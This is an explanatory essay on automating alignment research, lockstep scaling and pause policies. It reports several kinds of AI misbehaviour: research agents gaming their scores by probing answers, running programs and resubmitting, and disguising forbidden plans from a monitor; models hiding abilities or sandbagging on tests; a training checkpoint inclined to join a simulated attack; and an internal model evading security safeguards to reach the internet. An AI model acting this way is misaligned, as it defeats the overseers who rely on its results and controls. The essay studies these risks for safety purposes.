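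3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that generation 1 is scheming. A safety case is one form this can take.
4. If the risk is low enough, the laboratory puts generation 1 to work, including on the assessment of generation 2.
5. People hand over more of the research each time, and eventually most of the responsibility for it.

At an early stage, AI agents run experiments and write tests, while people choose what to measure and decide what the results mean. Later the agents also invent the measures, propose new lines of research and write the assessments. People then act more like research funders who read the reports. The hope is that each generation will be able to align the next, if the next is only slightly more capable.

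An "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) is Carlsmith's term for an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the same job. So people who could build the superintelligence on their own could also build an MVP first and have its help with the rest. They might be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence without it. I. J. Good also wanted to ask a machine how to control machines, but his machine would already have been far more intelligent than people.

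This is a good reason to try to build the alignment researcher first, but it doesn't show that people can. The plan also has to work even if the AIs' aims drift from one generation to the next, and that drift could be worse if each generation judges its successor.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. The capability loop is partial or full recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely helps them make more capable AI safe to use. Alignment research is the most important part of the safety loop, but AI can also estimate risks, secure computer systems, watch for rogue agents and help rivals negotiate a slowdown. People stay safe if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop or restrains it.

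Carlsmith expects disaster if AI speeds up capability research while alignment research still depends on slow and scarce human labour, unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or people hold back capability for a long time.

The best time to hold back AI capabilities may be in what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity. If only a short pause is possible, pausing earlier would mean getting less help from AI, and pausing later would mean working with systems that could take over. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting to slow down now rather than in 2023. Better computer security would widen the sweet spot, because systems would have to be more capable to escape or seize power.

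There may be no sweet spot, since a system that can transform alignment research may also be able to take over, or laboratories may pass through it too quickly. If the sweet spot spanned a fourfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do, and that length kept doubling every four months, it would last eight months. People might also fail to get useful safety work from systems capable of it. Carlsmith accepts that there is good reason to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last moment. An earlier pause could also make a later one easier by giving people practice.

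Others think that human researchers must make radical progress on alignment before AI can help safely. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who say the plan has an "ordering error" because people need to solve alignment before they can safely use AI to solve it. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders went further. They thought that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting the problem. That would probably require pausing AI development for many years.

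Carlsmith thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI's help now, before anyone has made a very serious effort to use it. The objection about ordering is strongest for work that nobody could check, where people would have to trust the AI, and weaker for work whose results people can measure. Two experiments in 2026 tested how much AI could do when the results were measurable.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

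If people have to train AI that is smarter than they are, their feedback will contain mistakes that it should not learn. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best achievable score − teacher's score)

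Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 65% by learning from the teacher's answers, it has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models and the task of judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 hours, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

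The agents clearly did useful research, including in directions where the human researchers had expected them to fail. But if the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The two people also tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring any number of times.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that when the researchers tried the methods on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, which was still twice the human result. Another recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming performance worse.

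The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the score by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the best and give its original score as 0.78, not 0.97. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore not have been tested on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents started with.

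The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. When asked to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether their score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Anthropic says the researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

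Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. The company does not take the result to show that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. But a general method for weak-to-strong supervision would help with the harder problems too, because people could use it to train AI on research that they can judge only imperfectly.

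### Ten measurable failures

A later experiment was closer to the work that laboratories do on their own models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery, revealing private information and giving harmful answers when tricked. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small open model.

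Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. If an automated monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not train the model on answers from a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

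Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on each test. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not score well by succeeding on some tests and neglecting others. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

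Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each fault secret from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every fault, to an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

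For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for methods from six researchers. However, Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human idea.

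The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would look good by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

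Human guidance didn't help the agents much either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups of runs did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan, and a few runs included more than one kind of cheating. None of these attempts became a reported method. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and because the monitor relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, it might have missed cheating that was hidden more carefully.

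In the part of the study closest to the generation-by-generation plan, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training examples for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus.

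This result is impressive, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The early version had already learned from some alignment material. Sonnet also optimized directly for the same kind of audit that produced the final figures, so those figures probably overstate how well it aligned the model. The study covered only ten known faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

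They also worry that alignment research will slow down relative to capability research. Their agents could try so many methods because each took half an hour. Some faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days. If each trial took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to run 150 trials.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried repeating the whole process. In each round, the system attacked a model with tricks that elicit harmful answers, searched for training that would make the model resist them, and kept the best version that passed fixed checks on safety and usefulness. The next round started from that version. The table shows how often an unfamiliar kind of attack succeeded and how well the models answered difficult science questions.

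| Model | Rounds that helped | Successful attacks, before and after | Science questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 80.5% to 17.0% | 83.8% to 86.9% |
| Ministral | 2 | 100% to 27.7% | 71.2% to 66.2% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 98.7% to 37.7% | 87.4% to 88.4% |
| Safin | 1 | 64.8% to 43.4% | 72.2% to 73.7% |

All four models ended up more resistant to this attack than the leading models in the comparison, and the attack succeeded 56.7% of the time against the best of those. But the process stopped after one to three successful rounds because no new version passed the checks. Zheng and colleagues call it "recursive" only in a limited sense, because the search procedure and the tests stayed the same. Carlsmith's safety loop requires a safer model to become a better safety researcher, which did not happen here because an older model, GPT-4o, guided the research throughout.

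### How a false assessment can survive review

The agents in these experiments worked towards scores that people had chosen in advance. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, are concerned with the work that remains. They argue that the plan could lead people to deploy a badly misaligned system with confidence, even if no AI is sabotaging the research. Their argument runs as follows:

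1. Nobody can measure directly whether a very capable system is aligned, because that would mean giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe and seeing what it did.
2. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much it says about the new system.
3. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, for which they had no good evidence.
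4. If people train AI researchers by rewarding work they approve of, the AI learns to produce work that looks right to them. Any mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
5. Researchers then combine many results into one safety assessment. If they overlook what the results have in common, the assessment can be far too confident even if every result is correct.
6. The laboratory deploys the system. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but here the first sign of it could be a catastrophe.

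Human researchers also make mistakes that other people miss, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because some will be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an AI doing research might give a test file a name from which the model being tested can work out that it is being tested for scheming. AI can also produce far more research than people can carefully read, and may eventually use arguments people can't follow.

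Shared assumptions are a subtler problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. To see how much this could matter, suppose researchers begin by thinking the system is equally likely to be scheming or not. A system that isn't scheming would pass the test in every paper, and a schemer would have a 50% chance of passing each test.

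If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all ten about once in a thousand times, so ten passes lower the estimated risk of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that lets a schemer pass every test, a schemer has about a 10% chance of passing all ten. The risk after ten passes is then about 9%, some ninety times what the researchers think. Another hundred papers that relied on the same theory would hardly change that risk.

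People make this mistake too, but different groups often start from different assumptions and criticize one another's work. In a reply to Leike, Pfau, who co-wrote the argument, says that this independence makes human science trustworthy. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may share blind spots. Pfau adds that checking a few difficult judgements would not be enough. Even an agent doing a routine programming task decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, and checking every such choice is impractical.

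Something like this false reassurance has already happened. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of an Anthropic model, saved during training, that was strongly inclined to join a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it. Only a different kind of test revealed the problem, and that test existed because of the real attack a few months earlier.

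Reviewers who know that AI research contains mistakes, but not where, could trust all of it less, for example by giving a thousand AI papers the weight of ten good human ones. That would protect them from false confidence but lose much of the speed that made automation attractive. They would still have to decide how much less to trust the research, and they might get that wrong for the same reasons.

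So the argument doesn't show that a false assessment is likely. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often one would occur, and they conclude that people need to train AI to make these judgements well. Leike remains more optimistic, writing in the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", despite the deception and cheating that some earlier models showed after heavy training on tasks with rewards.

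### The last alignment work people do

Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all the remaining alignment research and then step aside, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. If they haven't aligned it well enough, nothing they learn later can change the result. Conitzer doubts that people can do this work well without a good idea of what self-improvement would lead to.

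Conitzer allows one possible exception. If the AI could simulate human beings perfectly and consult the simulations as it worked, people would in a sense still be contributing. But nobody can do this now, and an imperfect simulation would rely on what the AI had learned about people, which is part of what alignment research is trying to get right.

Defenders of the plan can reply that the last piece of work is much smaller than the whole problem, because people would have to align a researcher about as capable as themselves, and that researcher would have to align something only slightly more capable. This makes the job easier, but it doesn't restore people's ability to make corrections. Conitzer points out that in the past two years leading models have failed in several new ways that people didn't clearly anticipate. If people had stepped aside two years ago, the AI would have had to notice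 those failures and decide that they mattered.

The objection is weaker if people stay involved. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best experts from a "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. A laboratory could have an expert-level AI and still review its work, stepping in only when something looked wrong. But that review could become a formality, like that of the judge in Conitzer's comparison, who defers to an opaque program.

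Conitzer does not oppose getting some help from AI, and thinks automated alignment research is better than nothing if people start full self-improvement anyway. But Conitzer considers relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and has the impression that even the method's most enthusiastic supporters don't feel at all ready to rely on it.

### Keeping to work that people can check

The simplest response is to automate only research that people know how to check. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number went up, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. In ordinary science, they also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can do little except think and argue, and they often still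 disagree.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. People have a good record of judging experiments, and researchers can rerun a model thousands of times and look inside it, which biologists can't do with a person. Carlsmith also thinks a large amount of experimental research might be enough to build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances. Yet a safety case combines many kinds of evidence into a single judgement about risk, and Carlsmith accepts that this judgement is partly conceptual. If AI were restricted to work that people can check, people would still have to make that judgement themselves, and this is the task that worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

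Formal proof is a stronger check because a computer can verify each step no matter who wrote it. For example, AI could prove that important software has no security holes of a certain kind, which would make it harder for a rogue system to escape. But these proofs, like proofs about self-modifying programs, cover only what people can define. In the weak-to-strong study, agents worked out the correct answers from the scores that the scoring program was supposed to give them. A proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented this.

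For work that is hard to check by experiment or proof, researchers hope to use AI to improve people's judgement, an approach called scalable oversight. They might break a hard question into easier ones, or have two AI systems debate it while a person decides which has the better argument. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the easier questions would still need expert judgement, and that no existing method is good at combining answers that depend on the same assumptions. Early results with debate are mixed. Pfau found that giving an AI judge more criticisms helped mostly by averaging out its errors. Searching for the most damaging criticism added little, except in one setting with programming problems.

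Another approach is to train AI on research tasks that people can judge and hope that it does equally well on tasks they can't. Researchers can test this with problems whose answers they already know. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI's training. Physicists who don't know the field would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help, and specialists could check whether they had succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues propose planting mistakes in a collection of papers and seeing which ones reviewers miss.

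The results of such experiments can be measured, so AI could run many of them. This is the best answer to the objection that the plan is circular, because AI would begin with work that people can check and use it to improve their ability to check the rest. People would still have to judge whether success on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them, and a scheming AI might recognize the experiments as tests.

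### Whether capability research is easier to automate

Capability research is probably easier to automate than alignment research, mainly because researchers can test its results directly and safely. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares ways of getting feedback by how direct and how safe they are. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them, while trying it on cells in a dish is safe but less informative. A company that wants more capable AI can train a model, test it and see whether it makes money. An equally direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligence and see whether it caused a catastrophe.

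Laboratories usually train their models by rewarding them for results that a computer can verify. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this may improve the models' capability research more than their alignment research.

Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect a smaller difference. Capability researchers also need AI that doesn't flatter them or cheat, so companies have a strong financial reason to solve those problems. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments. But a mistake in a safety case could be impossible to undo, whereas a capability researcher who is fooled may have to restart a failed training run. Companies may also solve the shared problems too late, after they have automated most of their capability research.

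AI can make alignment research much faster and still leave people less safe if it speeds up capability research more. Suppose that, without AI's help, learning to align dangerous systems would take four years and building them would take six. Now suppose that AI makes 95% of capability research ten times faster, but only 60% of alignment research. By Amdahl's law, capability research becomes about 6.9 times faster overall and alignment research about 2.2 times faster. The dangerous systems then arrive after about ten months, and the methods for aligning them after about 22.

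Faster AI would not close this gap, because even if AI did its 60% of the alignment research instantly, the remaining human work would take over a year and a half. For the methods to be ready in time, either laboratories would have to slow their capability research, or AI would have to do about 87% of alignment research at ten times the speed, including much of the work that people find hardest to check.

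## Whether capability and safety can be kept in lockstep

Slowing capability research lets alignment research catch up only if laboratories slow down early enough and for long enough. The strictest way to do this is lockstep, in which a laboratory advances capability only as fast as its ability to make the resulting systems safe. Pachocki endorses the principle, writing that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". To follow it, a laboratory has to know how capable its system is, how capable a system it could safely handle, and how wrong it might be about each, and somebody has to be able to stop the work.

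### A training run that has to stop

Let *C* be a system's capability, and *S* the highest capability that people could handle safely with current methods. Lockstep means keeping *C* below *S*. Researchers raise *S* when they find better ways to train, test and monitor AI. *S* can also fall, for example when models stop putting their reasoning into words and monitors have less to read.

Nobody knows either figure exactly. Suppose the laboratory's estimates are *c* and *s*, that *c* could be too low by *a*, and that *s* could be too high by *b*. A model in training also keeps improving while staff test it and argue about the results. If it gains *r* points a week and a decision takes *t* weeks, the laboratory has to start the process of stopping when

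*c* + *a* + *rt* ≥ *s* − *b*

In a hypothetical case, the laboratory's last model scored 100 on a capability scale. The safety staff think their methods would work up to 130, but they could be 10 points too optimistic, and the capability tests could read 6 points too low. The new model gains 2 points a week, and a decision takes two weeks. The left side of the formula is then *c* + 10 and the right side is 120, so the laboratory has to act when the model scores 110. This happens five weeks into training, when the model still appears to be ten weeks from the 130-point limit. The chief executive will want to know why an expensive run is about to stop when nothing has gone wrong.

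The capability score may be wrong by more than 6 points. Testers might have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model might have recognized the test and underperformed on purpose. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and says that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A moderate overall score could also hide one very dangerous skill. METR's researchers are having trouble measuring capabilities too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds, in the rest of its title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Claude Mythos Preview had already come close to the limit of METR's tests of long tasks.

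The safe limit is harder to estimate, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Staff might set it at 130 because they expect the monitors that caught planted sabotage by the last model to catch it in the next. If they learn in the fourth week that the new model can do much of its planning without writing it down, they might lower the limit to 105, which the model has already passed.

A margin for error only helps if it is large enough, and nobody can safely find the right size by testing a very capable AI to failure, as engineers do when they load a sample beam until it breaks. The errors in estimating capability (*c*) and safety (*s*) may also have the same cause. A model that hides both its abilities and its aims makes *c* too low and *s* too high, so the laboratory can't assume that one error will offset the other.

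Finally, the order to stop has to hold, even though by the fifth week the company has paid for the chips and perhaps promised customers a new product. Ending the training run isn't enough if staff can still use the half-trained model to help build its successor, or if a thief can copy it and continue training it.

The laboratory can resume training when its researchers raise the safe limit. If they raise it by one point a week, a model that gains two points a week while training can train only half the time. In the long run, lockstep makes capability grow at the same rate as safety. But if researchers can raise the limit only by studying stronger models, both will stop growing once capability reaches the limit. Lockstep therefore depends on researchers being able to learn more about safety from the models they already have, as Amodei believes they can from today's models.

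Carlsmith divides the problem similarly, into the ability to make more capable AI safe, the ability to judge the risk of each step, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back when necessary. A laboratory that was very good at making more capable AI safe would seldom need restraint. But restraint can't make up for poor judgement of risk, because a laboratory that misjudges the risk doesn't know when to hold back.

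### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. More than 16 companies later agreed to follow safety plans of their own. In the original policy, Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to keep safety in lockstep with capability at set thresholds rather than continuously. Each level of capability required matching security and safeguards, and if capability got ahead of them, Anthropic would pause training until they caught up.

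In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is harsher and accuses the company of abandoning its promises and removing key tripwires for self-improvement.

Some thresholds remain, and people already disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed one. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which METR reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concludes, as Anthropic did, that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,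 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. An early warning is meant to come before there is much danger, so both judgements can be right. But the warning is not much use if people are still debating four months later whether the models crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's Preparedness Framework as "guiding hard tradeoffs". The April 2025 version has two thresholds. A model with "high" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. The "critical" rule is better for self-improvement, because self-improvement happens before release. The rule seems to have had some practical effect in August 2026, when OpenAI moved its work on Astra into more secure environments.

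But the same version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That resembles Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. A rival's carelessness may change what a company should do, but it doesn't make the company's own model easier to control. In the imagined run, *S* stays at 130 even if the laboratory decides to pass it because a rival did.

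### Amodei's plan and what followed

Amodei's September 2026 plan for "pacing the frontier" tries to bind rivals as well. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so they can check its training process as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

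Anthropic took the first step by itself, and the second and third have barely begun. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge doesn't limit anyone's pace. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

In a second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law instead. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

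1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models, and can block internal training as well as release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Developers wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Developers may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

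The fifth part calls for capability and safety to advance in lockstep, and the second provides the power to stop. Whether this works depends on what counts as a "matching" gain, and someone would have to find a way to measure that.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the fourth part. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

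Such a wait delays research by less than its own length because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, staff do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. The wait matters more under full self-improvement, when a laboratory might otherwise go through several generations of models in a month. The last column of the table below shows how many generations could fit into a year if training took no time.

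| Waiting period | Time lost in the example | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 days | 4 |

A three-month wait between generations would allow four a year, which might leave time for a serious safety case for each, so it could prevent a runaway process. A two-week wait would allow 26, too many for that, so it is mainly practice. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the two-week wait.

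Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, which gives that work a head start. But somebody has to decide which projects count as safety or security work. Some safety work also makes AI more useful, as training from human feedback did, so a determined research team could probably describe many of its projects as alignment.

A waiting period also doesn't keep capability and safety in lockstep by itself, because it ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing. Pachocki's proposal comes closer. He wants to turn frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's into widely mandated "safety bars" that developers must meet before they continue. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

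Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Lotz also reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and that these limits would change over time.

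Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. The company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of the dozens already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

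If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, a six-week delay postpones growth of about 27%. This is a modest slowdown, but it shows that a leading company can stop before an accident forces it to. The weakness is that Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied, so the people who want the next model also decide when it is safe to train it.

### Evaluators who can watch but not stop

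Outside evaluators are supposed to fix this. Since October, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to leave some sensitive findings out of their reports.

In November METR reported that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

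The redactions may be justified. If the evidence would teach rivals how to speed up their research, publishing it would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some laboratory staff. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands. The objection that matters most for keeping capability and safety in lockstep, which Gyges ranks last, is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei compares embedded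 evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges replies that those supervisors work for the government, and bankers who break the rules can go to prison.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but the evidence since September is more favourable to METR on independence. METR has publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold and disclosed how much the company removed from its report. Gyges also accuses Amodei of a "malicious lie" for comparing METR's role to bank supervision, but a bad analogy is weak evidence of malice or lying. METR's access has made it a useful observer, but giving it the power to stop a training run would take something like the second part of Amodei's proposed law.

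Legislators have not gone that far. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them decide what would make them stop. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to lockstep. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, and those who sign a voluntary code of practice commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developers write the criteria for "acceptable", so under the law further capability depends mainly on their own judgment of safety.

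### Checking a pause in several countries

A stop that covers several companies needs rules that they all follow. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out such a scheme in 2023:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
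4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and prepare safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the safeguards meet a set standard.

The third step matters most because it lets the company that finds the danger report it without losing its place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or the law. But rivals who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, which is probably one of the legal difficulties Amodei has in mind.

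The scheme also assumes that everyone reports failures and really pauses. In their report for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark say that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would have to specify what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. They argue that rivals can check on each other, citing the 1987 treaty in which America and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, but warn that such arrangements took decades to build.

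AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A missile silo has one purpose, but the chips used to train a model can also run it for customers. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use shows how busy it is, but neither reveals whether it is training a forbidden model. Mark Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that could let inspectors check how chips are used (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

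Inspectors would also have to detect secret training runs quickly. If they had a 20% chance of noticing a run each month, they would catch a six-month run about 74% of the time but a two-month run only 36% of the time. As researchers find ways to train with less computing power, secret runs could become shorter and smaller. Christiano's proposal to stop improving algorithms would be even harder to check, since a good idea can be written down in a notebook.

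In September 2026 several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asked for international management of the risks. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognized that companies could not manage the risks alone. But he also wanted them to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He took this demand from Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief.

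That is close to the solve-first view, and it leaves open how much research would be enough. Brakel also warned governments not to shield AI companies from legal liability. Amodei agrees, writing in his second essay that obeying a new AI law should not protect companies from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

The Toda Peace Institute published a different criticism of Amodei's plan, arguing that a coalition of democracies is too small to deal with the danger if it is as great as he says. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have wider legitimacy but would probably take years to set up. The laboratories could act within weeks, although so far nobody can hold them to their commitments.

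### Whether the laboratories are still racing

In November the Future of Life Institute publicized a statement condemning Anthropic. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, several Nobel laureates and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which Anthropic had named a month earlier as a possible evaluator. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic of warning the public that self-improvement could cause extinction while telling investors that it is a competitive advantage. The institute quotes the filing for Anthropic's sale of shares, in which the company warned that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

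Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. A company can sincerely fear a race it is taking part in, but a company that wanted to keep its lead might also call for restraint. According to Scientific American, sceptics read Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause as business strategy, partly because it came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares.

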